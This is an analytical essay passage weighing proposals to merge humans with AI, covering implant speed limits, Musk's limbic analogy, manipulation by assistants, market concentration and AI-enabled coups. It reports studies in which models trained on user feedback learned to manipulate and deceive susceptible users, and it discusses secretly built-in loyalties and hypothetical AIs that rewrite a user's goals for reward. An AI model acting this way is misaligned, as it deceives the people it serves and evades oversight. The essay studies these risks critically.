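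*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial that tried to improve the collaboration. Seventy clinicians and a customised chatbot each gave their own diagnosis, and the chatbot then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when they went first, compared with 75 per cent for clinicians using conventional sources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, higher than the pairs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

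Bean and colleagues tested people without medical training in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Chatbots given a description of a medical problem by the researchers named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. But when 1,298 members of the British public role-played the same problems and consulted the chatbots themselves, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked.

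Bean's trial is the strongest support here for Kasparov's view that the interface is what matters, because the AI's knowledge wasn't reaching the person. Some participants left out important symptoms, and a good implant might help with that. But the chatbots often mentioned a relevant condition that participants didn't include in their final answers. A faster link would deliver both right and wrong suggestions sooner, and the person would still have to choose between them.

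All three trials used models that AI companies have since surpassed. Newer models might be better at drawing the right facts out of people, which would raise the pair's score, but they might also score higher alone. The contribution premise depends on the gap between these scores, so advocates would need a trial that compared an AI alone with the same AI connected to an implant user. Current implant trials instead test what paralysed patients can do with the device that they couldn't do without it.

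### A brain that can't keep up

The OpenAI employee who posts online as roon raised a more basic objection in June 2026: a merged system would still contain a brain running at biological speed, however fast the rest became. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips switch billions of times. As the AI and its link to the brain improve, the brain becomes the slowest part of the system, and the AI either slows to the brain's pace or operates without it.

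Suppose an AI that manages a port makes 600 decisions an hour, and a person needs a minute to think about each one. She can either approve every decision, which slows the port to a tenth of the speed it could run at, or let it run at full speed and consider one decision in ten. She could ask to see only the important decisions, but then something has to pick them out quickly, and that will presumably be the AI.

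The objection is stronger against implants than against uploading, because an uploaded mind might in principle run as fast as its computer allowed. Even if the objection holds, a slow person could occasionally add something valuable. If she catches one error a month that would have closed the port for a week, the company should keep her. But the objection does rule out her taking part in everything the AI does, which Musk seems to have in mind when he says the AI would be you.

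Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, turns a similar worry into a small mathematical model. He writes Φ<sub>H</sub> for the processing capacity of a natural brain and lets an implant add as much machine capacity as engineers can supply. He then assumes that any processing that determines whether a person truly consents to something must happen in her brain. The machine can prepare the decision, but the information it passes to her, I<sub>flow</sub>, can't exceed what her brain can handle. If g stands for how much authentic consent these resources allow, then:

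I<sub>BMI</sub> = g(Φ<sub>H</sub>, I<sub>flow</sub>) ≤ g(Φ<sub>H</sub>, Φ<sub>H</sub>)

In the model, the limit on what an implant user can genuinely agree to doesn't depend on the machine, so doubling the machine's power leaves that limit unchanged. AI ability grows exponentially in the model and eventually exceeds anything the user can keep up with. Kitamura proposes adding brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, because he counts extra living tissue as part of the brain that consents. He accepts that adding more tissue increases the risk that people stop being the same person.

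The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption about consent, and someone who agrees with Clark and Chalmers would reject that assumption. If Otto's notebook can be part of his mind, perhaps a machine can do part of a person's consenting. A person can also consent to a general policy without considering each decision it leads to, as people do when they hire a lawyer.

Kitamura's model is still useful because it separates the pair's performance from the human's authority over the work, two things that usually go together. In the model, the implant user's processing capacity has no limit, so she and her machine could in principle match any AI. She falls behind only because her authority is limited and Kitamura counts just the part of the work that she can authentically approve.

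### Doing the research together

Weston and Foerster, who both work on AI at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that the field is too eager to create AI that improves itself without human help. They want companies to keep people useful by training AI specifically to do AI research with them, which they call "co-improvement". People and AI would choose problems, design tests, run experiments and analyse the failures together. Weston and Foerster expect this to bring progress sooner than full automation, because people and AI are currently good at different things, and to be safer, because people could redirect the research at every stage.

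The proposal relies on training the AI to collaborate and developing tests of how well it does so, and it requires no surgery. This fits the evidence from the medical trials, where the design of the collaboration mattered more than access to a capable model. It also involves people at an important stage, since the research determines what later AI will be like.

But Weston and Foerster offer no experiment showing that joint research is faster. They also accept that in the long run AI will surpass humans "in all task metrics, and by a large margin". This is hard to reconcile with their hope that humans will always be a necessary part of economic, scientific and other decisions. If AI becomes better at every part of research, including collaboration, laboratories will need some reason other than speed to keep their human researchers.

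Co-improvement makes more sense as a way to use a limited period well, much as Licklider saw his partnership between people and computers. How long that period will last is uncertain. The test by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that experienced researchers still have something to add, but Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads is rising rapidly, so this may not last.

### Being needed for skill and being needed for permission

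Advocates of merging can concede that the human doesn't improve the pair's performance and still argue that people should be in the system. The human might be the slower and less skilful half of the pair but still supply its goals and make its actions legitimate, as a patient does by consenting to surgery. Vaccaro and colleagues make the related point that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the right standard for the pair can be whether it outperforms a human working alone.

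The reply is sound, but it makes the person's power depend on her authority to approve the work instead of her skill. She could use her skill to bargain by refusing to work, whatever her employer thought of her, but withholding approval gives her bargaining power only while others treat her refusal as binding. A company that could run faster without her signature has a reason to get around it, and more reason if it has competitors that have already done so.

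Kasparov unintentionally offers a warning about this in his interview with Conversations with Tyler. He said people thought lifts without operators were too dangerous until a major strike in New York changed their minds. Operators had kept their jobs partly because passengers wanted a person there, but passengers decided they could do without one when the strike left them faced with climbing the stairs of the Empire State Building.

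People can defend a legal right to consent through courts and elections. A rule that certain AI systems may not act without human approval could last a long time if governments enforced it on everyone. But the rule would have to restrict AI, and it would protect people without implants just as well, because they could give or refuse approval on a screen. An implant would strengthen their authority only if it helped them understand what they were approving.

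## The third brain layer and whose goals would steer it

Even if AI becomes better than people at every kind of work, a person merged with an AI could still decide what the work is for. Musk suggested roughly this in 2024, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him what use humans would be to a superintelligence. He saw "some argument for humans as a source of will" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). That person would stay in control even if the AI did nearly all the thinking, as long as the steering premise held and her goals directed the AI.

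Musk supports this premise with an analogy he has repeated for years. At the 2016 Code Conference, he said that a "third digital layer", which he called the tertiary layer in later interviews, could work with its user as the cortex works with the limbic system (Hoffman, *Elon Musk Thinks A.I. Will Take Over*).

### How a simpler system could direct a cleverer one

In Musk's account, the limbic system supplies drives such as hunger, anger and lust, and the cortex does the thinking needed to satisfy them. Suppose someone feels hungry. She uses her cortex to remember a good noodle bar, check whether she can afford it and plan the walk there. The limbic system can't do any of this, and Musk says it has no comprehension of it, but the hunger it supplies is why she goes. In his 2019 conversation with Fridman, Musk said that "the dumb thing controls the smart thing" and described the human brain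 as a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it.

Musk's favourite example is sex. People put a huge amount of thought into having it, usually without trying to have children, and he finds this absurd except as a way of pleasing the limbic system. In 2024 he extended the example to dating apps, which use a great deal of computing power. A desire that starts in the limbic system therefore already drives the cortex and, through it, phones and data centres. A superintelligent layer would join the end of this chain. In a benign scenario, he said, the AI might simply be trying to make the limbic system happy.

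Musk's brain analogy counters his own house-cat argument, which assumes that a wide gap in intelligence always puts the more intelligent party in charge. If he is right about the brain, the limbic system steers the cortex even though the cortex is far more intelligent. He adds that people seem content with this arrangement, since he has never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either part.

Some of Musk's answers to Fridman don't quite fit this picture. Fridman objected that people also want things like power and an end to suffering. Musk replied that the wish for power is probably limbic too, but accepted that some goals are more "cerebral", such as his own interest in the nature of the universe. If the cortex can form goals of its own, it does more than serve the limbic system, and by the same analogy a digital layer might form its own goals too. Musk even hopes that AI will share his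 interest in the universe, which may be a good goal for an AI but wouldn't have come from its user's limbic system.

### What neuroscientists say about the layers

Musk's picture resembles the triune brain, a model that the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed in the 1960s. Urban uses MacLean's diagram on Wait But Why to explain the brain. In MacLean's model, the human brain evolved in three stages. The reptilian brain came first and handled instinct and routine. Early mammals then evolved a limbic system for emotion and the care of young, and later mammals evolved the neocortex for language and reasoning. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* quotes MacLean's description of these parts as "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory.

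Brains didn't evolve this way. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) write in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* that neurobiologists gave up the idea long ago, although it survives in introductory psychology textbooks. *Art therapy and neuroscience* explains that reptiles have counterparts of both the limbic system and the neocortex, which differ from ours in size and proportion. If MacLean were right, they would have neither. Musk's 2024 remark that "even reptiles have" the limbic elements is closer to the modern view than to MacLean's.

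The supposedly ancient parts also kept evolving. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* reports neuron clusters in the human brainstem that its authors did not find in other species. It also notes that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, expanded alongside the cortex, although under MacLean's scheme it should have stayed much the same.

Musk could drop the evolutionary story and lose little, because his argument depends only on one part of the brain setting aims and another working out how to achieve them. But those roles aren't cleanly divided either. According to *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures*, limbic structures take part in many systems, and emotion contributes critically to abilities such as social decision-making. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who still did well on intelligence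 tests after surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. But Elliot had lost much of his emotional response, and he could spend an afternoon working out how to sort some documents. The damage was to his frontal cortex, which is supposed to do the planning, and it seems to have harmed his planning by cutting it off from feeling.

It is still true that what an animal knows and what it wants can change separately. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, of the University of Michigan, taught rats that whenever a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt, a craving they had never felt before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted any salt while craving it. They had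 learned nothing new about the lever, but a bodily need had reversed their response to it.

The rats are reasonable evidence that a fairly simple signal can redirect a more complicated store of knowledge. They support the orthogonality thesis, the general idea that intelligence doesn't bring any particular goals with it. But Musk has to show that a superintelligent layer would serve its user, and if intelligence can go with almost any goal, the layer could equally well serve an advertiser.

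### Why the cortex looks after the body's needs

Like the brain's two hemispheres, the cortex and the limbic system share one body, so both die if it starves. They grow from the same genome, and genes for a cortex that ignored hunger or fear would usually have disappeared along with the animals that carried them. They also share a reward system. Midbrain neurons release dopamine in both the frontal cortex and the limbic structures, which influences what each learns.

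An AI's objectives come from its training and its owner. Developers train a large language model to predict text and then reward it for answers that human raters or automatic tests score highly, so its behaviour reflects what they chose to reward. The owner can retrain it or give it instructions that the user never sees. The model also does not share the user's bodily needs, such as hunger.

Engineers could try to give the AI a stake in its user's survival, perhaps by making it shut down when she dies. An AI with plans for the future would then have a reason to keep her alive, but not a reason to do what she asked. It might, for example, confine her to her house if that were the most reliable way to keep her alive.

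The analogy also leaves out how the limbic system influences the cortex. Hunger makes food more attractive and everything else harder to think about, so it changes the cortex's goals. A person whose brain only sent requests to an AI couldn't change the AI's goals in this way. For the analogy to work, her needs would have to affect the AI's goals as directly as hunger affects hers.

### Dieting, contraception and an AI that knows better

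Despite these shared interests, the cortex often overrides the drives it is supposed to serve. Someone on a diet can be hungry, see a cake and leave it alone. Contraception is a subtler case. Musk treats sex without procreation as proof that the cortex works for the limbic system, and in one sense it is, because the couple get the pleasure they wanted. But sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and people worked out how to satisfy the desire without having them.

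People can also weaken a drive instead of resisting it, as they do with drugs that reduce appetite. Some of Urban's interviewees want brain implants to go further. The neuroscientist Moran Cerf told him that an implant could let people enjoy the taste of chocolate cake while their bodies received something healthier. Naam imagined asking an implant to turn down his craving for sugar. In both cases, a cleverer system would edit the drives that Musk says are in charge.

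Suppose a digital layer managed its user's wishes the way she manages her own drives, and she wanted to ring her former boyfriend at two in the morning. The AI could block the call, as a dieter refuses cake. It could let her talk to a convincing imitation of him, so that she felt better without reaching anyone. Or it could use the implant to remove the longing. In each case the AI would have made the decision, though she might be grateful for it in the morning.

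A defender of Musk could say that the dieter is still obeying her limbic system, because she diets out of vanity or fear of illness. That may be so, but if every goal counts as limbic, we can't use the claim that the limbic system is in charge to predict who wins when a person and her AI disagree. A better defence is that most dieters eventually regain the weight, so the drives win often enough to show that the cortex isn't simply in charge either. But the limbic system and the cortex are fairly evenly matched, while Musk expects the digital layer to be vastly more intelligent than the cortex.

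Making the limbic system happy would also be a dangerous goal to give an AI. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and found that the animals would repeatedly press a lever to receive a pulse of current in certain brain areas. An AI connected to a brain implant might be able to please its user more reliably with a similar pulse than with anything she had asked for.

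### An AI that guesses what its user is trying to do

Experiments on BCIs offer more direct evidence than anatomy does about who steers a coupled system. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles tested a BCI with an AI "copilot" that tries to infer what the user wants and helps her do it. The four participants, one of whom was paralysed, wore caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, so nobody needed surgery.

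In one task, participants moved a cursor to one of eight targets and held it there. The copilot predicted the target from where the cursor was heading and adjusted the movement. The paralysed participant hit targets 3.9 times as fast with the copilot as without it. In another task, a copilot with a camera helped participants use a robotic arm to move four blocks around a table. The paralysed participant finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot, but couldn't do the task without it.

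The steering premise holds up well here. The participant chose the target and the AI did much of the steering toward it, like a driver who takes a passenger where she asks to go. But the researchers had chosen the possible targets in advance. A copilot designed for eight targets has no good way to detect that someone wants to stop halfway between two of them, and it will tend to treat her attempt as an error.

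An assistant in ordinary life wouldn't have a list of eight targets, so it would have to rely on what it knew about the user. Suppose it has learned that she chooses coffee over tea nine times in ten. Today she wants tea, and a noisy brain signal is twice as likely to look the way it does if she wants tea as if she wants coffee. To combine the two pieces of evidence, the assistant multiplies the odds:

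9/1 × 1/2 = 9/2

The odds still favour coffee by 9 to 2, a probability of about 82 per cent, so the assistant brings her coffee. A much clearer signal, 50 times as likely if she wants tea, would change the odds to 50 to 9 in favour of tea. With only the noisy signal, the assistant would be right nine times in ten over the year, but it would overrule her every time she changed her mind.

A better implant would help with this problem, but an assistant's average score would hide it, because the assistant would look very accurate as long as its user was predictable. To find out whether the user or the assistant was steering, researchers would have to look at the occasions when the user wanted something unusual.

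### Feeling in control

An implant user would presumably notice if she kept getting coffee when she wanted tea, but she might not notice smaller substitutions, because the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something, can be wrong.

In a 2010 experiment, Margaret Lynn and colleagues used a fake brain-computer interface. They told participants that they could move a line on a screen with their thoughts, but a computer program was moving it. Participants reported more intentions to move the line when it moved often than when it rarely moved. They seem to have inferred their intentions partly from the line's movement.

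Nathan Evans and colleagues (2015) used a real brain-computer interface, which let healthy volunteers control a cursor through signals recorded from the scalp. The researchers sometimes showed the volunteers a different movement from the one the computer had decoded. This generally made them feel less in control. But when the false movement corrected a badly controlled one, they could feel more in control, even though the movement on screen had less to do with their brain activity.

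Implant users may have a more reliable sense of agency, since their signals are better. In 2022, Andrea Serino and colleagues reported on a paralysed man whose implant controlled electrical stimulation of his arm muscles. They varied whether what he saw and felt matched the movement he was attempting, and found that his motor cortex responded to mismatches and carried information about whether the action felt like his. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one man making simple hand movements, and he knew exactly which movement he was trying to make.

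Musk's idea is that a good enough link would make the AI's work feel like the user's own. It might well do so, but these results show a problem with relying on that feeling. Evans's volunteers felt more in control when the computer helped them towards what they wanted, and a capable AI would do that nearly all the time. The feeling of control could therefore be strongest in the people whose AI was doing the most, and they would have lost one of the usual warnings that somebody else had taken over.

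### When the assistant changes the goal

In the cursor task, the user had a target in mind before the AI began to help. People often start work with only a vague idea of what they want, and an assistant can then influence the goal itself.

Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, based on the now long-outdated GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those without one to argue that it was good for society. In a survey afterwards, their opinions had also moved towards the assistant's, and most of them hadn't noticed that it was biased.

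Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, who wrote about other social issues. Their attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Suggestions that appeared as people wrote changed attitudes more than a list of similar arguments did, so the arguments alone don't explain the change. Warning people about the bias, beforehand or afterwards, didn't prevent the change.

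The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing, so we don't know how long the changes lasted, and nobody gave up a deeply held belief. Friends and newspapers change people's minds too. But the AI in this study only typed suggestions on a screen, which anyone could ignore, during a single short task. An AI that someone consulted hundreds of times a day through an implant would have far more opportunities to influence their opinions.

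It would also be hard to show that anything had gone wrong. If someone had asked Jakesch's participants whether their posts reflected their views, many would have truthfully said yes, partly because the assistant had changed those views. Gutoreva and colleagues describe "partial identity sharing", in which users adopt AI-generated preferences and ways of reasoning and come to see them as part of who they are. If they are right, a close enough merger may make it unclear which goals are the human's.

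One test is whether the user would have ended up with the opposite goal if her assistant had leaned the other way. If so, whoever set the assistant's slant had more control over the outcome than she did. That was the case for some of the people in these experiments. The test is harder to apply to someone who has used a single AI for years, since nobody can see how she would have turned out with a different one.

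### An AI that takes its goals from one person

Advocates of merging have a good reply to most of this. The AI in these experiments got its goals from somebody else, whereas a digital layer could learn them from the person it was connected to. Musk told Fridman in 2019 that brains can't change much to suit a machine, so the machine has to do nearly all the adapting. Suppose an AI adapted to one woman over many years and learned to tell from her brain signals when she was pleased, uneasy or disappointed. Her reactions would then shape the AI's goals, as hunger and pleasure shape the cortex's. It would have no other source of goals, so it could be far more intelligent than she was and still work for her.

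This improves on the original analogy by giving a reason why a clever system might serve a simpler one, rather than relying on the hope that it will. But it assumes that the AI has no other source of goals, which is unlikely. A company would almost certainly start from a general model that it had already trained on other people's writing and to its own standards. The user's signals would adjust an AI that already had habits and limits, and the company could keep changing those.

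The AI would also need a way to select which of her reactions to learn from. At midnight she wants to keep watching videos, but she also wants to be someone who goes to bed on time. The first wish may well produce the stronger signal. An AI that followed Musk's suggestion and made her limbic system happy would play the next video. To act on her considered wishes instead, it would need a theory of which wishes count, and its developers would probably have to supply one.

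The most serious difficulty is that an AI that learns from her satisfaction can increase its reward by changing what satisfies her. Suppose she wants to write a novel. If the AI helps, she will be frustrated most evenings for two years and then, perhaps, very proud. If it gradually persuades her that she never wanted to be a writer, she can soon be moderately content. An AI trained to maximise her contentment over those two years could therefore earn more reward by talking her out of the book.

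In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get it. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly towards everyone else. Extra safety training helped in some cases, but in others it made the manipulation subtler. Because the users were simulated, and the researchers had deliberately made some of them easy to exploit, we can't infer from the results how often this would happen with real people. The results do show that learning from a user's reactions isn't enough to make an AI loyal to that user.

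The reply could still work if engineers could make an AI adopt a person's goals without tampering with those goals. But that is a large part of the control problem, which Musk hoped merging would solve. Such an AI would also be safe to use on a laptop, although an implant might give it better information about what its user wanted. Even a layer that followed its user's goals perfectly wouldn't settle the philosopher Susan Schneider's worry that someone who replaces enough of their mind with AI may not survive the change. If so, the AI would be pursuing the goals of a person who no longer existed.

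## Merging billions of people to keep power over AI dispersed

An AI that faithfully pursued its user's goals would still be dangerous if the user wanted to rule the world and nobody else had an AI as good. Musk's answer, the dispersal premise, is that nobody could dominate a world of billions of "human-AI symbiotes".

Musk's reasoning in the Wait But Why interview is close to the usual case for democracy. A philosopher king might govern very well, but most dictators turn out to be "quite horrible", so it is safer to spread power even if the results are often mediocre. He also compared powerful AI to Superman, saying it would be great if everyone came from Krypton, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a problem. He was explaining why he and Altman had founded OpenAI, which was partly to share its discoveries so that no one developer would get far ahead. Urban extended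 the comparison to merging, and argued that a world full of Supermen would have "lots of checks and balances".

A planet of Supermen might be fairly safe because they are all so hard to hurt. If people gained Superman's strength but kept their ordinary skin, one bad-tempered man could kill everyone in his street, even though his neighbours were just as strong. Urban's checks and balances therefore depend on people being able to defend themselves, which equal strength doesn't guarantee.

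Even if nobody dominates, people may not get what they want. Musk said that if AI is linked to the will of a large number of humans, the outcome will be one that a large number of humans desire. But if a thousand people fish the same lake, and each asks an obedient AI for more fish, the AIs will find the fish faster than their users could and soon empty the lake. This would happen although no fisher had power over another and none of them wanted an empty lake. They would need a way to agree on a limit and enforce it, and Musk doesn't explain how billions of merged people would do this.

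### From a billion implants to dispersed power

Even the narrower claim, that nobody would dominate, takes several steps to reach from the fact that a lot of people have merged. Each step has its own condition:

1. Billions of people have an AI layer, and theirs are not much weaker than the best that anyone has. This requires broad access.
2. Each layer works for the person who has it. This requires users to control the model and its updates.
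3. Nobody further up the supply chain can redirect many people's layers at once. This requires independent suppliers.
4. Nobody can use her own layer to overpower everyone else. This requires defence to keep pace with attack.

Musk's promise that anyone who wants a layer could have one meets only part of the first condition. OpenAI's early openness was an attempt to meet the third, but the company now does not openly release its most capable models.

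### Who would get the best version

In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) thinks the first condition will fail because the technology billionaires will "never permit the masses to join them", and points to their gated communities and bunkers as evidence of how they like to live. In the earlier Truthdig essay, Torres argued more generally that a utopia always leaves someone out.

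Torres's prediction is about Altman's hope of uploading minds, and it seems too confident when applied to implants. Companies have made fortunes by selling phones to almost everyone, and a company with a safe, popular implant would have the same reason to sell it widely. Buterin, who also argues for merging, points out that a divide already exists between people who can and can't use ChatGPT.

A more likely failure is that nearly everyone gets a layer, but a few people have far more computing power behind theirs. Suppose a firm rents half of its computers in equal shares to a billion customers and keeps the other half for its directors' projects. The directors then have a billion times as much computing power as any one customer. The customers could match them only by all acting together, which is much harder for a billion people than for a few directors. Wide adoption wouldn't remove this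 gap, because each person has only one brain to connect, while a company can run as many copies of an AI as its machines can handle.

Torres also asks who will own the computers that digital minds run on, which is a harder question for advocates of uploading than the one about access. Buterin regards uploading as the ultimate protection from physical harm, since people could back themselves up instead of guarding their fragile bodies. But backups protect against accidents much better than against whoever owns the hardware, which an uploaded person would need in order to think. Torres imagines autocrats using this dependence to torture people indefinitely.

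### Three firms and a billion users

Now suppose that a billion people have equally good layers, and that three firms supply them, with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the users. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's share and adding the results:

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

Dividing 1 by this total gives about 2.6, which means the market is as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal-sized firms. A market of a hundred equal firms would score 0.01. The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market as highly concentrated above 0.18, and this market's total is more than twice that.

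The number of users doesn't appear in the calculation. If another two billion people merged and chose among the three firms in the same proportions, there would still be about 2.6 effective suppliers. Musk's "billions" is therefore a count of people with a layer and doesn't measure how many separate decisions determine what the layers do.

Even 2.6 could be an overestimate. If the two smaller firms license their model from the largest one, all billion people use the same model and there is effectively one supplier. The implant maker and the developer of the AI behind it can also share an owner. Musk's companies already make both implants and AI, and OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs.

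Suppliers would matter less if people bought a layer once and kept it unchanged, but software companies update their products after selling them. Suppose the largest firm sends its 500 million users an update that makes the AI describe one side in a referendum slightly more favorably. If only 2% of them change their votes as a result, 10 million votes change. Like the participants in Jakesch's writing experiment, many of those people might not notice the influence. To outside observers, they would all appear to have made up their minds independently.

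Users could have a right to refuse updates. But old software tends to have known security holes, so someone who refused updates to her implant to protect herself from the manufacturer might expose herself to hackers. She would need someone other than the manufacturer to examine the update and, if necessary, repair the old version.

Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has experience of trying to keep a system decentralised. People who help run Ethereum can choose between several versions of the software, and its developers try to prevent any one version from running more than half of the network. The share of the leading version, Prysm, fell from over 70 per cent to below 45 per cent by 2023, which Buterin attributes to deliberate, coordinated effort rather than the market. This is encouraging, but Ethereum's users could switch by installing a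 different program, whereas an implant user might need another operation.

Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, gives reasons to think that no single AI will end up in charge, whether or not humans merge with AI. Extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, hardware is physically hard to scale up, and the leading competitors are close together. If so, Musk's fear of a monopoly is less urgent. But power balanced among several AIs, or among the firms that own them, is much more concentrated than power balanced among billions of people. Three companies can keep one another in check while giving their customers little say. Buterin doubts that even this balance would last, because an AI that could improve itself might quickly pull ahead of the rest.

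### Seizing power with better AI

A coup can collapse if enough soldiers and officials refuse to take part. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, letting a very small group, perhaps even one person, take over a state.

They describe three things that would make this easier. The head of a state or company could use AI systems loyal to him in place of staff who might refuse an order. Someone could secretly build loyalty to himself into AI that other people use, and an AI that helped design its successors could pass the loyalty on to them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

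Merging billions of people would help against some of this. A population with excellent AI assistance might be quicker to spot a plot and organise against it. But merging wouldn't make a ruler's AI soldiers any more likely to disobey. Secret loyalties would become more dangerous, because the plotter would have a hidden influence on the thoughts of the people he was plotting against. With the three firms above, corrupting one model would be enough to reach half of the merged population.

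Exclusive access is a problem even if the company intends to sell its AI to everybody eventually. Suppose the capability of the best AI doubles every four months, and a company tests each model privately for a year before releasing it. Its staff would always have AI eight times as capable as the public's. Careful testing is a good reason for a delay, so the company could create this gap without anyone intending to misuse it.

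Davidson and colleagues share Musk's view that access to AI should be wide. They want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups so that no small group has them to itself. They also want outside audits of models for secret loyalties and rules that stop AI from assisting with coups. A parliament or court could use such AI on an ordinary computer. It would gain influence from having the AI and the legal authority to act on what it found, and it is unclear what implants would add.

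### A thousand malicious people

Suppose access is equal, users control their own layers, and there are hundreds of independent suppliers. If a billion people became far more capable and one in a million of them were malicious, a thousand people would want to cause a catastrophe and have superb help with it.

Urban would presumably answer that malicious users are outnumbered a million to one. How much that helps depends on the kind of attack. Any one of the other users can find a hole in widely used software before a malicious user does, and her repair can protect everybody. A new biological virus is harder to deal with, because a vaccine has to reach people one at a time and the virus may reach them first.

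Suppose each of the thousand makes one attempt, independently of the others, with a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. Even if police managed to find and stop half of them beforehand, the chance that the other 500 all failed would be only about 1 in 150. Better defences could do much more. If they cut each attacker's chance of success to one in a million, the chance that any of the thousand succeeded would be about 1 in 1,000, even if none were caught beforehand. The attackers could try again the following year, so the defences would have to keep improving as attacks did.

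The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the pessimistic case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if physics had turned out differently and anyone could have made a nuclear explosion from simple materials. Bostrom thinks any large population includes a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at stopping individuals before they act and at cooperating across borders. He and Matthew van der Merwe later wrote, in Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, that they regard the hypothesis as an open question, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

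In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm, whether with guns, germs or hacking. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the trend has already begun. But Hanson was writing before today's AI existed, and the merger argument is about a large and sudden increase in what each person can do, which past data may not help much to predict.

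If Bostrom is right, dispersing power could be self-defeating, because people frightened of the dangerous thousand would want somebody to watch the whole billion. Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everyone would have to wear, which would continuously upload video and audio for machines to analyse. A brain implant could be much more intrusive, since it might detect an intention before the person acted on it.

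It would also accuse many innocent people. A test that caught 999 of the thousand attackers and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand would still produce about a million false alarms among a billion users, or a thousand for each real attacker. Somebody would have to decide what to do with these people, and whoever ran the system would have the sort of power that Musk wanted to prevent.

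### Buterin's case for merging

Buterin has the most developed version of the dispersal argument, because he treats defence as a condition of dispersal. He calls his philosophy d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralised and democratic. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without relying on a central authority. His favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and helped its people stay free.

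Buterin's argument for merging, set out in 2023, starts with the alternatives. Like Musk, he thinks a superintelligence that looked after people would keep them as pets. He thinks the arrangement in science fiction such as *Star Trek*, where ordinary humans give orders to very intelligent computers, would be unstable. He asks readers to imagine that they are legally the slave of an eight-year-old, and thinks they could talk the child into signing a paper that set them free. In his view, several competing superintelligences might not stay in balance, and people would be pets even if they did. He thinks banning superintelligence would take a world government that could find every small group with enough computer chips.

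That leaves merging. Buterin wants to approach it in stages, which he restates in *d/acc* (2025). Developers would first build AI as a tool instead of an agent that acts on its own. They would then use virtual reality, sensors that read the electrical activity of muscles, and BCIs to create closer and closer feedback between people and AI. Eventually superintelligence would be a tightly coupled combination of the two. Buterin thinks involving a person at each step would make AI safer, because people would have less reason to hand high-level planning to a machine.

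He is much franker than Musk about the risks. He acknowledges that merging may be irreversible and may give powerful people further advantages, and that a BCI can read people's minds and write to them. He therefore wants an open-source movement focused on security to lead the work, so that outsiders can inspect the technology. In *d/acc* he admits that the leading BCI projects are proprietary, and explains that it is hard to build a business around a product designed to give nobody control. He proposes new ways for communities to fund such work as a public good.

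Buterin has a partial answer to the lake problem. He expects BCIs to help people communicate their thoughts and intentions in more detail. He is also enthusiastic about software such as Polis, which looks for points of agreement between groups who otherwise disagree, though people can use it without an implant. People who understand one another better may find it easier to agree on a fishing limit, but they would still have to enforce it.

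Buterin would counter malicious users by making their attacks fail. He imagines a new disease in 2042, when buildings already filter their air well and pocket devices warn people if the virus is present. Only 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the device beeps or stay at home when they test positive, but that is enough to end the outbreak within two months, without anyone needing to know who started it. He proposes similar efforts to secure computers and to help people recognise manipulation. One way to fund these efforts would be to make the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI hijacked it and caused a catastrophe, which would give owners a strong reason to secure it.

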